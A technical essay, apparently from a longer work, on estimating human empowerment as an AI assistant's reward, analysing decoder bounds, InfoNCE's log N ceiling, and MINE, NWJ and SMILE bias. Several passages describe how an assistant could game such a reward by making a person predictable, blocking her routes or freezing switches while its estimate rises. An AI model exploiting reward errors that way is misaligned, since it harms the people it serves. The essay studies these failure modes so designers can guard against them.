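Gregor and colleagues found their method hard to train with neural networks, so they also proposed an "implicit" version in which the option is just the whole trajectory of states and actions. At each step the decoder, which knows the final state, predicts the action, and the reward adds up log q(action) minus log π(action) over the trajectory, where π is the agent's policy. Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, showed that this reward omits something when chance plays a part. The probability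 of a trajectory is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses, so the full expression for the information contains a second sum,

Σ log [p(next state | history, action, final state) ÷ p(next state | history, action)]

In a deterministic world both probabilities are 1 and the sum is zero. In a noisy world the sum averages to zero or more, so omitting it tends to make the reward too low. The sum differs from trajectory to trajectory, so subtracting a baseline that depends only on the starting state, as Gregor and colleagues did, cannot cancel it.

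The evidence that the omission produces worse policies is experimental rather than algebraic. Kwon trained the original method and two corrected ones, which add learned models of the environment's responses. In deterministic grid and tree worlds, all three quickly reached the maximum. In noisy versions, only the original fell short of it. In a noisy grid with 35 rooms, the original failed to reach the far ones. Kwon attributes this to a bias that builds up along the trajectory, so that longer trips lose more reward. This is the two-room problem with a gap that depends on distance.

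I would read the measurements with some care, because the "true" information in these experiments is the entropy of the final state, estimated from samples. An option that includes everything that happened always determines the final state, so any variety in outcomes counts as information. Suppose an agent's only action is to open a door, and a coin toss decides which of two rooms lies behind it. The original reward is 0 bits, since there was no choice to decode, while Kwon's measure is 1 bit. The agent controlled nothing, so 0 describes its influence better. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid the problem by using directed information, which counts at each step only the information that the actions so far provide about the next state, given the states before it, and is 0 in the coin example.

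One of Kwon's tests doesn't depend on this choice of measure. In the 35-room world, the agent earned 1 point for entering an ordinary room and 100 for entering a special room, and lost 0.1 for each step. When each method was trained on a combination of these points and its own reward, the original converged to a suboptimal policy, while the one with a Gaussian mixture model of the transitions found the optimal policy. So the bias, or at least the reward that contains it, made the agent do worse at a task it was supposed to do well.

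When the corrected formula uses learned transition models, the estimate is no longer a lower bound, as Kwon states. Kwon instead proves a limit on the absolute error, made up of divergences that shrink as the models improve. While the models are still inaccurate, the estimate can be too high as well as too low.

### Whose behaviour, and how many samples

The remaining premises fail in more ordinary ways. Consider the requirement that the average run over current behaviour. If an assistant cut four wires this morning and the average still runs over last week's presses, the reading stays at 3 bits while the truth is 2. (A decoder that merely lags behind a changing policy, but that somebody scores on fresh data, is a milder problem, because its errors push the reading down.)

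*Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof, 2020) uses the bound to reward a robot for human empowerment as it crosses a space with five simulated people. For each person, the method draws actions from a "hypothetical human policy", a Gaussian distribution over velocities, and a trained network predicts the next state. The hypothetical policy and a Gaussian decoder learn together to raise the bound. The simulated people themselves follow ORCA, a collision-avoidance rule that picks each velocity deterministically. The bound therefore applies to an imaginary person in a predicted world. Using an imaginary person is legitimate if the aim is to measure potential empowerment, since capacity concerns what someone could do. However, errors in the predicted world can make the estimate too high or too low.

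The average also has to be estimated from samples, because computing it exactly is out of reach. Scoring the decoder on fresh samples gives an estimate that may be too high or too low but is right on average. If the decoder is scored on the samples it learned from, the estimate is too high. Suppose all eight buttons on a panel are dead, so the true information is zero, and four random presses are recorded. A decoder fitted to those presses gives each recorded button the share of presses it received. Its average log2 probability is at least −2, because the entropy of four recorded presses is at most 2 bits. The estimate is therefore at least 3 − 2 = 1 bit, whatever she pressed. Thousands of samples make this error negligible for eight buttons, but it is harder to rule out with five-step sequences and a large network.

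In some systems the reward only approximates the bound. After training their decoder, Mohamed and Rezende fit another network by least squares to approximate the bound's maximum over sources, and the agent pursues that network's output. A least-squares fit errs in both directions, so the inequality doesn't guarantee that this output stays below the true empowerment. They also weight the entropy term by 1/β, because without a limit on entropy the optimisation can diverge (with Gaussian actions, the spread can grow without end). The weighted objective stays below the true value if β is at least 1, as an upper limit on entropy implies, but setting β below 1 would overstate the entropy.

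### When the entropy belongs to a person

The entropy H(A | s) causes the most trouble for an assistant. In the grid world with 30 options, the designer drew them uniformly, so the entropy was log2 30 by construction. An agent also knows its own policy, but nobody has a formula for how a person picks what to do next. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* identifies an unknown entropy as the main obstacle to evaluating the bound in general. The entropy can be left out when training the decoder, because the decoder doesn't affect it. It can't be left out when training the assistant's policy, because the assistant's actions change how the person acts and therefore her entropy.

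The obvious remedy is a model m(a | s) of the person, used where the formula needs the probability of her action. The estimate then becomes the average of log q(a | s+, s) − log m(a | s), which is how much better one can predict her action after seeing the result than before. The average of −log m is the true entropy plus a divergence, so

estimate = I(A; S+ | s) − E[KL(p(a | s+, s) ‖ q)] + KL(p(a | s) ‖ m)

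Error in the decoder lowers the estimate, while error in the human model raises it. Suppose a person can press left or right, and the human model expects each half the time, but she always presses left and the decoder has learned this. The estimate is −log2 (1/2) + log2 1 = 1 bit, but the true value is 0 because her presses never vary. If both buttons work and she presses left nine times in ten, the true information is 0.47 bits and the estimate is still 1 bit.

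This is an overestimate, and an assistant can exploit it. The simplest human model gives all actions equal probability, and the estimate is then log2 of the number of actions plus the decoder's average log probability. On the eight-button panel, where one press in ten misfires, the estimate for a person who presses at random is 2.25 bits, which is correct. Suppose the assistant puts a bright "recommended" label on button 3 and she starts pressing it every time. The decoder can then predict her button without the lamps, so the estimate rises to the full 3 bits while the true information drops to zero. With a uniform human model, the assistant can therefore increase its reward by making the person predictable.

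A trained human model would eventually learn to predict that she always presses 3, and the excess would disappear. The assistant would still have an incentive to find situations where the model is wrong. Whenever the decoder is good and the human model is poor, the assistant earns reward for leading the person into behaviour that the model did not predict but that is obvious from the outcome.

Drawing the actions from the human model, as van der Heiden and colleagues do, avoids this error, but the bound is then valid for the modelled person, not necessarily the actual one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note the same limitation in their own inequalities, which apply to the actual human only as far as the model is accurate.

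Van der Heiden and colleagues measured how people fared around their robot, and the results are good. People took 9.1 seconds on average to reach their destinations, against 10.7 with SARL, a strong learned method without an empowerment term. They also took 9.1 seconds when they could not see the robot and so had no reason to swerve. Thirty volunteers who steered a simulated pedestrian rated the empowerment robot highest. The robot's training reward also penalised collisions and closeness, so the navigation results don't show how accurate the empowerment estimate was. The researchers did not compare the estimate with an exact value, and a robot trained on a bad estimate can still learn to keep out of people's way if the estimate is lowest where the robot blocks them.

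### What a better decoder would fix

The natural response is to train the decoder harder. If the gap were below 0.1 bits in every state the assistant can bring about, the two-room manoeuvre could reduce the person's empowerment by at most 0.1 bits, and the remaining incentive would be trivial. I think this argument is right within its limits, and the close match in Mohamed and Rezende's small rooms supports it.

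The argument depends heavily on the words "every state". A small average gap over the states visited so far is compatible with a large gap in room A, which the assistant has learned to avoid. Measuring the gap directly would require knowing the true value. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* sets out a matching upper bound alongside the lower one, and where both are available the true value must lie between them. But computing the upper bound requires the actual joint probabilities of actions and outcomes, and the decoder was introduced because those were unavailable.

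Some gaps also survive any amount of training, because the decoder's form cannot express the posterior. Belikov describes how a single Gaussian, fitted to data with two separate clusters, puts its centre between them. Similarly, if a person can walk round either side of a table to reach the same chair, a Gaussian decoder given only her final position will put its best guess straight through the table. If the assistant blocks one side, the entropy of her actions and the uncertainty that remains after she sits down both fall by one bit, so the true information does not change. The gap shrinks and the estimate rises, although she has lost one of her two routes. A more flexible decoder would remove this particular reward.

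No decoder removes the error in the human model, and a better decoder can let more of that error into the estimate. In the earlier example of the person who always presses left, suppose an untrained decoder gives each button probability 1/2. The decoder's error and the human model's error are both 1 bit and cancel, so the estimate is 0, which happens to be correct. As the decoder improves, the estimate rises to 1 bit.

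| Case | True information (bits) | Decoder's gap | Error of the human model | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A, eight buttons, decoder half informed | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Room B, four buttons, decoder perfect | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Always presses left, decoder untrained | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always presses left, decoder perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With a perfect decoder and an imperfect model of the person, the lower bound becomes an upper bound. The assistant's designer would therefore want the human model to be at least as accurate as the decoder, including in situations the assistant will create that the training data may not cover. The human model seems to me the harder of the two to train, because the person's habits may change in response to the assistant, and the model can be trained on the new habits only after she has formed them.

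## The limit that batch size puts on contrastive estimates

A decoder-based estimate requires the entropy of the person's actions, which has to come from a model of the person. Contrastive estimates avoid this by comparing each action's real outcome with the outcomes of other actions. The best known is InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) used to train networks without labels. InfoNCE needs only samples, and *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) attributes its success largely to its estimates varying much less from batch to batch than those of competing methods. But with a batch of N samples, its estimate can never exceed log N, even when the true information is higher.

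### How InfoNCE works

Suppose a person starts N times from the same state, and a researcher records each action a and the state s that followed it. A critic f gives every combination of an action and a state a positive score. The researcher scores each action with all N recorded states, of which one is its true partner, and divides the true partner's score by the average of the N scores. The InfoNCE reading is the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the N actions:

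reading = average over i of log [ f(a_i, s_i) ÷ (1/N) Σ_j f(a_i, s_j) ]

Training adjusts the critic to raise the estimate. This is the same as training a classifier to find the true partner among N candidates, since the estimate equals log N minus the classifier's cross-entropy loss. Van den Oord and colleagues show that the best critic's score is proportional to p(s | a) ÷ p(s), which is how many times more likely the state is after this action than in general.

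On the eight-button panel, the best critic gives a lamp a score of 1 with its own button and almost 0 with any other. Suppose the person presses buttons 2, 5, 5 and 7. For button 2, one of the four recorded lamps matches, so the average score is 1/4. The matching score of 1 is 4 times this average, and the base-2 logarithm of 4 gives 2 bits. Button 7 also gives 2 bits. For each press of button 5, two lamps match, so the ratio is 2 and the logarithm is 1 bit. The estimate is the average over the four presses, 1.5 bits, although the true information is 3 bits. With 256 random presses, each lamp appears about 32 times and the estimate averages 2.98 bits.

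The average in the denominator includes the true partner's own score, so it is at least 1/N of that score. The ratio is therefore at most N, and its logarithm is at most log N. This ceiling holds for any critic and any data.

The average reading is also a lower bound on the mutual information. Van den Oord and colleagues used an approximation to derive this, and *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* contains the first full proof. In a batch with one action and N states unrelated to it, each state has a ratio, which is its score divided by the average score. The N ratios add up to N, so by symmetry each averages 1 across batches. Multiplying the probability of each such batch by the ratio for its first state therefore gives new probabilities that still sum to one. In a real batch, the first state does follow from the action. The KL divergence from the real probabilities to the new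 ones equals the mutual information minus the average reading, and a divergence is never negative. The argument assumes that the critic was not fitted to the batch it scores.

In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025), a further result is that the bound is never exact at a finite batch size unless the information is zero. Even the best critic's average reading is a different quantity, a many-way version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which lies below the mutual information. How far below depends on the number of outcomes. For a panel on which every setting has its own outcome and the person chooses at random, a batch of 256 and a perfect critic give these averages:

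| Equally likely outcomes | True information (bits) | Average InfoNCE reading (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 2.98 |
| 16 | 4 | 3.96 |
| 256 | 8 | 7.17 |
| 1,024 (2^10) | 10 | 7.76 |
| 1,048,576 (2^20) | 20 | 8.00 |

The estimate is accurate for small panels, but it is almost one bit too low when the true information equals the ceiling, and it stops rising soon after. Beyond that point, each additional bit of true information adds one bit to the error.

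Even short action sequences can reach the limit. A person who makes ten moves, choosing from six actions each time, can produce 6^10, or about 60 million, different sequences, which can carry 25.8 bits. An estimate that high requires a batch of about 60 million, and even then it would average about 0.8 bits too low.

The best critic does not depend on the batch size N, so a designer can train it on small batches and use a large one only to compute the estimate, as *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* points out. The compute this takes depends on the critic's design. A separable critic processes actions and states in two networks and multiplies the results, which takes 2N network passes, or about 120 million for a batch of 60 million. A joint critic takes each action-state pair as one input, which takes N² passes, or about 3.6 × 10^15 for the same batch.

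### What a saturated reward does to an assistant

Suppose a panel has 20 switches, each up or down, and each of the 2^20 settings produces a different display. A person who sets the switches at random has 20 bits of effective empowerment. An assistant rewarded with the InfoNCE estimate on batches of 256 receives 8.00 bits. If the assistant freezes ten of the switches, the person's empowerment falls to 10 bits and she can produce only one in 1,024 of the original displays, but the assistant's reward falls by only 0.24 bits. If the panel had 30 switches, freezing ten would lower the reward by only 0.0002 bits.

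An assistant with a saturated reward is therefore almost indifferent to large losses of empowerment that leave the person above the ceiling, and it has as little reason to pursue further gains there. Any other term in the reward can then decide what it does. If keeping a switch connected takes even a little effort that the reward penalises, the assistant will get more reward by freezing switches until the estimate starts to fall noticeably.

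The assistant can also go from being indifferent between two options to preferring the worse one. Suppose it can take a person along either of two routes, each with two panels, and each panel gets its own batch of 256. The panels on the first route have 20 and 4 switches, for 24 bits of true information. Those on the second have 10 each, for 20 bits. The readings add up to 11.96 bits on the first route and 15.53 on the second, so moving from the first to the second raises the assistant's reward by 3.6 bits while the true total falls by 4. This is inflation by the definition used so far, and it happens with a perfect critic and an estimate that never exceeds the truth. The reading is too low by 12 of the 20 bits on the largest panel but by only about 2.2 of the 10 bits on each ten-switch panel, so the assistant can earn more reward from many situations near the ceiling than from a few far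 above it.

Small errors in the critic also matter more near the ceiling, because the estimates for 10 and 20 switches differ by only 0.24 bits. Suppose the critic has learned to recognise the positions of only nine of the 20 switches. The estimate is then the same as for a panel with 2^9 outcomes, 7.55 bits on average. If the assistant freezes ten of the other 11 switches and the critic learns the one that remains, the estimate rises to 7.76 bits. The assistant therefore gains by halving the person's information, as with the half-trained decoder.

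A critic could quite plausibly stop at nine switches, because nine positions are usually enough to pick out the true display from 256. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in networks that learn from video. A network can confidently tell the real next frame from random frames by following a few objects, and it often learns only those. Ozair and colleagues attribute this to the network's ability to exaggerate one small difference until it decides the comparison, after which nothing rewards the network for learning another. They demonstrated such incomplete learning on several image tasks built to contain a lot of shared information. Their evidence concerns what networks represent rather than what policies do, so applying it to an assistant is an inference. If the inference holds, the reward would neglect whatever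 the critic didn't need for telling outcomes apart, such as the contents of a document when its title is enough to identify it.

### What N samples can certify

A different estimator might get more out of the same 256 samples. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on how much more it could guarantee. Take any procedure that turns N independent samples into a number, and suppose that for every possible distribution of actions and outcomes this number is at or below the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for any distribution at all, and any N of at least 50, the number is at most

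2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 0.96. A procedure with this kind of guarantee is a distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound.

An example with repeats shows why. Suppose 256 random settings of a large panel produce 256 different displays. This happens about 97% of the time if the panel has 2^20 displays, and about 61% of the time if it has 2^16. A procedure that reported 20 bits whenever it saw no repeats would therefore be wrong on the smaller panel about 61% of the time, which breaks the guarantee. N samples without repeats can only show that the number of outcomes is probably not much smaller than N², and log N² is 2 log N. The theorem's proof constructs a smaller distribution of this kind for any large one.

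For N = 256 the theorem's limit is 16.1 nats, or 23.2 bits, far above the InfoNCE ceiling of 8 bits, so the theorem explains only part of the trouble with InfoNCE. Among 256 random settings, we would expect about 32 matching pairs of displays if there are 2^10 displays and 0.03 if there are 2^20. Counting matches would therefore distinguish the two panels almost perfectly, using the same samples for which the InfoNCE estimates differ by 0.24 bits. The theorem's constants also don't rule out certifying the 25.8 bits of the ten-move example with about 640 samples, although they don't guarantee that any procedure can do it. The theorem becomes a practical obstacle when the information is much larger, since certifying 100 bits requires at least 9 × 10^13 samples.

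McAllester and Stratos also prove a version with a limit of ln N, the same as the InfoNCE ceiling. It applies when someone knows exactly how likely each action and outcome are to occur together but can only sample the actions and the outcomes separately. They call this setting awkward, since anyone who knew that much would normally know more.

Both results limit what a procedure can guarantee, not what an estimator can output. An estimator that gives up either condition can report large values and may well be right. Someone who already knows that all 20 switches work and that the person sets them at random can report 20 bits without collecting any samples. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator that subtracts one learned entropy from another. It has no ceiling and no guarantee, and like other estimators without a ceiling, it can exceed the true value.

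Partial knowledge of a system can be enough to get a guaranteed lower bound without the limit that batch size imposes. *ML-PWS* (Reinhardt, Tkačik and ten Wolde, 2026) measures how much a system's response reveals about a signal that changes over time. It trains a network to predict the response from the signal, then averages the predictions over the known distribution of signals, using any number of simulated signals. This gives a lower bound that the number of recordings does not cap. In one test with 1,000 training sequences of 30 steps each, the estimate was indistinguishable from the true value, while InfoNCE and two other critic-based estimators, MINE and SMILE, fell far below it. In another test, where the signal affected only the variability of the response, the critic-based estimators detected almost no information.

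The test with 30-step sequences resembles scoring a person's whole sequence of actions, so its result is a fairly direct warning about using InfoNCE to do that. The remedy is harder to apply to human empowerment, because an experimenter who generates the signal knows its distribution, but here the signal is the person's behaviour. An assistant using the method would need a model of how the person acts, and errors in that model could make the estimate too high, as they can with a decoder.

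### When the ceiling matters

The batch size limits how far an assistant can inflate its reward. With a batch of 256, the reward never exceeds 8 bits, whatever the policy does and however inaccurate the critic is. This limit still allows large errors, because a critic, like a decoder, can overfit the presses it is scored on. If the critic memorised random noise on the display of a dead panel, the estimate could reach 8 bits when the true information is zero. A working eight-button panel gives only 3 bits.

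One action out of six carries at most log2 6, or 2.58 bits, and with a batch of 256 the estimate for a person who chooses at random averages 2.57 bits. Designers can therefore mostly ignore the ceiling if they reward each human action separately and all N samples start from the same state.

The limit can affect the estimate once the assistant's reward covers sequences of moves. With six actions per move, three moves carry up to 7.75 bits and four carry up to 10.3, so a batch of 256, which has a limit of 8 bits, can become too small at the fourth move. Real people may stay below the limit for longer, since InfoNCE estimates effective empowerment and most people do not act at random. If habit leaves half a bit of information in each move, ten moves carry only 5 bits. The estimates would then be distorted mainly for people who have many options and use them unpredictably.

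The ceiling can also limit estimates for single actions if the samples start from different states. Suppose there are 1,024 rooms, each with its own eight-button panel, and each sample comes from a random room. The critic scores the room and button together against the lamp that lights up. The room alone narrows the lamp to eight possibilities, so it supplies 10 of the 13 bits of true information. With a batch of 256, the average estimate is 7.76 bits if the critic uses only the room and 7.97 if it also uses the button. The person's choice, which an empowerment reward is meant to measure, therefore adds 0.21 bits to the estimate instead of 3. This shrinks any reward that subtracts one contrastive score from another to isolate the action.

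Drawing all the samples from the same starting state would avoid this, but an assistant in a varied environment may never see the same state 256 times. When outcomes are as detailed as camera images, even a coarse description of the starting state may predict them well enough to bring the estimate most of the way to its ceiling.

### How many samples are enough

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, tested neural estimators on data for which they knew the true mutual information. They generated ten hidden pairs of related variables and passed each side through a fixed random network, which turned it into 500 observed numbers. When the true information was 4 bits, InfoNCE recovered it from a few hundred samples, fewer than the 500 numbers in each observation. When it was 8 bits, InfoNCE levelled off near 7 bits however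 many samples they collected, because that is the ceiling for their batch size of 128.

Below the ceiling, the number of samples needed depended on how many hidden variables carried the information. Abdelaleem and colleagues spread a total of 4 bits over 10, 100 or 500 variables. With 10 variables, each contributed 0.4 bits and the estimate approached the truth. With 100, each contributed 0.04 bits, and even about 100,000 samples recovered only part of the total. With 500, the estimate stayed far too low. For Gaussian data, they derive a rule that the number of samples should be at least of the order of K² ÷ I, where K is the number of hidden variables and I is the information. For 100 variables and 4 bits, this gives a few thousand samples, far fewer than the 100,000 that fell short. The rule therefore better describes when information becomes detectable than when the estimate becomes accurate.

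The same distinction appears in their test with images of handwritten digits. Each pair consisted of two distorted images of the same digit, so the shared information was the digit's identity, which is log2 10, or about 3.3 bits. About 500 pairs were enough to detect that the images shared something, but an accurate estimate took several thousand. With 16,384 pairs, the estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. For small colour photographs, the estimate was still rising at around 100,000 samples when they trained the network from scratch, but it levelled off quickly when they used a network pretrained on images. An assistant built on a large pretrained model might have a similar advantage if the model already represents the effects of the person's actions.

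Since the true value is normally unknown, the procedure of Abdelaleem and colleagues includes checks for an unreliable estimate. The first check determines when to stop training. On a fixed dataset, the estimate from the training samples keeps rising past the true value, and its curve gives no sign of when this happens. The estimate from held-out samples rises and then collapses. Abdelaleem and colleagues stop training when the held-out estimate peaks and report the training estimate from that point.

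Next, they divide the data into two equal parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and repeat the estimate on each part. If the average estimate changes along a straight line as the parts get smaller, they extend the line back to estimate what an unlimited dataset would give, and use the scatter between parts for the error bars. If the line curves, they report that the estimation failed. In the first experiment, with 4 bits and ten hidden variables, this gave a nearly exact estimate from 256 samples. In their tests it never substantially overestimated the information. They caution that a straight line can still mislead if the critic is too simple or its training is unstable.

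A straight line would probably not reveal saturation either. An estimate stuck at 7 bits because of a batch of 128 should stay near 7 for every division of the data that leaves enough samples, so the line would be flat and look reassuring. Abdelaleem and colleagues handle saturation separately, by treating any InfoNCE estimate close to the logarithm of the batch size as a sign that the true value is probably higher.

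Scoring the same situation with a batch twice as large is a simple way to check whether batch size limits the estimate. Going from 256 to 512 samples raises the average estimate for the eight-button panel by 0.01 bits. The average for the 20-switch panel rises by 1 bit, as much as the ceiling does.

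## Estimates that can exceed the true value

The log N ceiling of InfoNCE exists because the average in its denominator includes the true partner's score. MINE, NWJ and SMILE, three widely used estimators, compute that average from other pairs and have no such ceiling, so their estimates can exceed the true information. Their formulas use natural logarithms, so the estimates are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

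### The normalising term

Take the recorded actions and the states that followed them. These are the real pairs. Matching each action with a state that followed some other action gives shuffled pairs. A critic T(a, s) gives every pair a score, which may be negative. The Donsker–Varadhan formula, named after two mathematicians, states that

I(A; S) ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − log (average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

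This holds for any critic T. The argument is the same one that makes InfoNCE a lower bound, where the shuffled pairs are reweighted by e^T divided by its average. The two sides are equal when T is the log density ratio, log(p(s | a) / p(s)), plus any constant.

MINE (Belghazi et al., 2018) trains a network to make the right-hand side as large as possible, estimating both averages from a batch. The second average, the normalising term, is hard to estimate from samples because it averages exponentials, so a few rare pairs with high scores can make up nearly all of it.

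Suppose a panel has 148 buttons, each with its own lamp, and the person presses at random. The true information is ln 148, or 5.0 nats. A well-trained critic scores a lamp 5.0 with its own button and −5 with any other. A shuffled pair matches by chance once in 148 times, and a match contributes e^5, about 148, so the true normalising average is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0. The exact formula therefore gives 4.99 nats. But 18% of batches of 256 shuffled pairs contain no match. In those batches the sampled average is e^−5, its logarithm is −5, and the estimate is 5 − (−5) = 10 nats.

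McAllester and Stratos use a simple lemma to describe the general problem. An event with a probability of at most 1/N is absent from N samples at least a quarter of the time. They also found a mistake in the proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. The proof applied a standard inequality for averages of bounded quantities to the exponential of a bounded quantity, as if the exponential had the same bounds. With the mistake corrected, the number of samples required grows exponentially with the range of the critic's scores.

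Training on the sampled formula can make the error worse. When a batch contains no match, the network can raise the estimate by lowering the scores of mismatched pairs, and doing so doesn't reduce the estimate in other batches. Belghazi and colleagues reduce the bias in training by using a moving average of the normalising term across batches. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* shows that the resulting updates are exact for a different formula, which is a true lower bound. It follows from the inequality log x ≤ x/c + log c − 1, which holds for any positive c, by setting c to the moving average. Anyone using MINE could therefore report this bound instead.

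NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, sets c to e, which gives

I(A; S) ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − (average of e^(T−1) over shuffled pairs)

The logarithm around the sampled average is gone, so a batch gives the right answer on average for a fixed critic. The best critic is now 1 plus the log density ratio. For the 148-button panel, with the scores raised by 1 for NWJ, the readings depend on chance matches as follows:

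| Chance matches among 256 shuffled pairs | Share of batches | MINE reading (nats) | NWJ reading (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 31% | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 27% | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 15% | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 4 or more | 10% | 4.2 or less | 3.7 or less |
| Average over all batches | | 5.8 | 5.0 |

The average MINE reading is 0.8 nats too high, while NWJ is right on average and too high in about half of the batches.

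With more information, the NWJ estimate is still correct on average, but only because of very rare batches. On the panel with 20 switches, the true value is 13.9 nats. NWJ gives 14.9 nats in 4,095 batches out of 4,096 and about −4,081 in the remaining one. Clipping rewards to a sensible range, which is common in reinforcement learning, would remove these rare corrections and leave an estimate that is always 1 nat too high.

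### How large the noise is

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove a lower limit on this noise. With the best possible critic and n independent shuffled pairs,

variance of the NWJ reading ≥ (e^I − 1) ÷ n

where I is the true information in nats. The proof is short. The average density ratio over shuffled pairs is 1, and the average of its square equals the average density ratio over real pairs. That average is at least e^I, because the average of an exponential is never below the exponential of the average. Subtracting 1 gives the variance for a single pair, and dividing by n gives the variance for the batch.

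With 5 nats and 256 samples, the lower limit on the variance is 147.4 ÷ 256 = 0.58, so the standard deviation is at least about 0.76 nats. The 148-button panel is exactly at this limit because its outcomes are all equally likely and each button always produces the same outcome. At 10 nats the standard deviation is at least 9.3 nats, nearly as large as the quantity being estimated, and reducing it to 0.76 would take about 38,000 samples.

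The result requires that the variance of the density ratio exists and that the critic is already optimal. A worse critic can give a less noisy estimate, but its bound is looser. The result holds for NWJ at any batch size. Song and Ermon prove it for MINE only as the batch size goes to infinity, so for MINE it is a rough guide at 256 samples. In their test on transformed 20-dimensional Gaussian data, the variance of NWJ grew exponentially with the true information.

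### Less noise, at a price

Song and Ermon's remedy, SMILE, uses the Donsker–Varadhan formula but clips e^T between e^−τ and e^τ in the normalising term, where the designer chooses τ. They train the critic separately, as a classifier that tells real pairs from shuffled ones. In their tests, SMILE's variance was up to nearly a hundred times smaller than NWJ's, with similar bias.

The clipping limits the noise whatever the true information is. The standard deviation of the normalising average is at most (e^τ − e^−τ) ÷ 2√n, or 0.07 for τ = 1 and 256 samples. (Song and Ermon print the corresponding variance without squaring the difference, which seems to be a slip, since a quantity confined to a range can have a variance of a quarter of the squared width.)

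But clipping also changes the value that the average converges to. On the 148-button panel with τ = 1, a match counts as 2.7 instead of 148, and a mismatch as 0.37 instead of almost nothing. The normalising average is then 0.38, so the estimate is 6.0 nats instead of 5.0, even with a perfect critic and unlimited data. With a perfect critic, the excess can be anything up to τ.

With τ = 5, SMILE estimates the information in the 148-button panel almost exactly. Suppose an assistant then moves the person to a panel with 20 switches, where two thirds of the settings leave the display dark and each of the others produces its own display. The true information is 4.89 nats, slightly below the first panel's 5.00, but the SMILE estimate rises from 4.99 to 5.29, even with a perfect critic and no sampling noise. This happens because clipping caps the rare, very large density ratios that the second panel's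 information depends on.

*On Variational Bounds* offers a compromise that remains a lower bound on average. It mixes the InfoNCE denominator (weight α) with a learned normaliser (weight 1 − α). This raises the ceiling from log N to log (N ÷ α), or from 6 to 12.6 bits for a batch of N = 64 and α = 0.01. That value of α gave the best estimates in a test with a strongly nonlinear relationship. None of the methods compared, including this one, had both low bias and low variance when the information was large and the batch small.

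How often these estimators overshoot in practice depends on the data. Abdelaleem and colleagues trained SMILE on Gaussian data with a fresh batch at every step, and found that it began to overestimate when the true information was high. When they passed the same kind of data through random networks, SMILE and every other estimator they tried came out too low. MINE and SMILE also fell far short in the time-series tests by Reinhardt and colleagues, where data were scarce. A critic that has learned little lowers the estimate by more than the sampled normaliser raises it. Overshooting is therefore mostly a problem with capable critics, so a reward based on these estimators could become more prone to it as training improves the critic.

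### How selection turns noise into bias

An estimator can be right on average for every state and still overestimate empowerment in the state that a policy picks. Suppose an assistant can bring about any of 1,000 states in which the person has the same true empowerment, and each state's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The largest of 1,000 such errors is on average 3.24 standard deviations above zero, so the highest estimate exceeds the person's true empowerment by about 1.6 nats on average. With ten states, it would exceed it by about 0.8 nats.

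Selecting the highest estimate can also hide real differences. If one of the 1,000 states were truly better than the rest by one nat, it would have the highest estimate only about one time in eight.

The effect on training depends on whether the same errors recur. Noise from the choice of shuffled pairs is redrawn with every batch, so if one batch overrates a state and the policy returns there, the next batches will usually give lower estimates. After 100 batches per state, the standard deviation of the average is 0.05 nats, and the state with the highest average is overrated by only 0.16 nats. Redrawn errors therefore slow training but don't consistently draw the policy to particular states, provided they average to zero. NWJ's errors do so with the best critic, but MINE's leave an excess of 0.8 nats on the 148-button panel, however many times the measurement is repeated.

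Errors the critic has learned do not average out. If it overrates a certain kind of room, it will do so in every batch, and averaging only makes the wrong estimate more precise. A policy that finds the most overrated of the 1,000 states can return to it and collect the extra 1.6 nats each time, until someone retrains the critic on data from that state.

Whether a fixed error in the critic can push the estimate above the true value depends on the formula. InfoNCE and NWJ also use the critic to score shuffled pairs from the same state, so the error can only lower the average estimate. Selecting states by that estimate then favours those it underestimates least. If the designer drops the normalising term and uses the critic's score directly, nothing offsets the error, and the estimate can exceed the true value.

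### Why an InfoNCE critic cannot be used on its own

A designer can use the score directly as a reward for each step, because it gives a number for one action and one outcome. The average log density ratio over real pairs is exactly the mutual information, and inserting a learned ratio into this definition gives a plug-in estimate. The designer needs no shuffled pairs to compute it, so it has no ceiling and no noisy normaliser.

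Ryu and colleagues point out that InfoNCE does not supply the ratio needed, because its critic learns the density ratio only up to a multiplicative constant. The InfoNCE formula divides one score by an average of scores for the same action, so multiplying all of those scores by 10 does not change the result. The constant can also differ from one action to the next.

On the eight-button panel, the true ratio for a lamp and its own button is 8, and log2 8 gives the correct 3 bits. A critic that scores every match 1 does equally well on InfoNCE, but its plug-in estimate is 0 bits. One that scores every match 80 gives 6.3 bits. Multiplying the true ratio by an arbitrary constant would do little harm if the constant were the same for every button, because the ranking of policies would not change. But suppose the constant is 10 for button 3 and 1 for the others. When the person presses buttons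 at random, the plug-in estimate averages 3.4 bits. If the assistant gets her to press button 3 every time, the estimate rises to 6.3 bits while the true information falls to zero.

Their repair, InfoNCE-anchor, adds a "none of these" option to the task of picking the true partner from K candidates, and some batches now contain no true partner. The probability of "none of these" is ν ÷ (ν + sum of the K scores), where ν is a fixed positive number, usually 1. Each candidate's probability is its own score divided by the same total.

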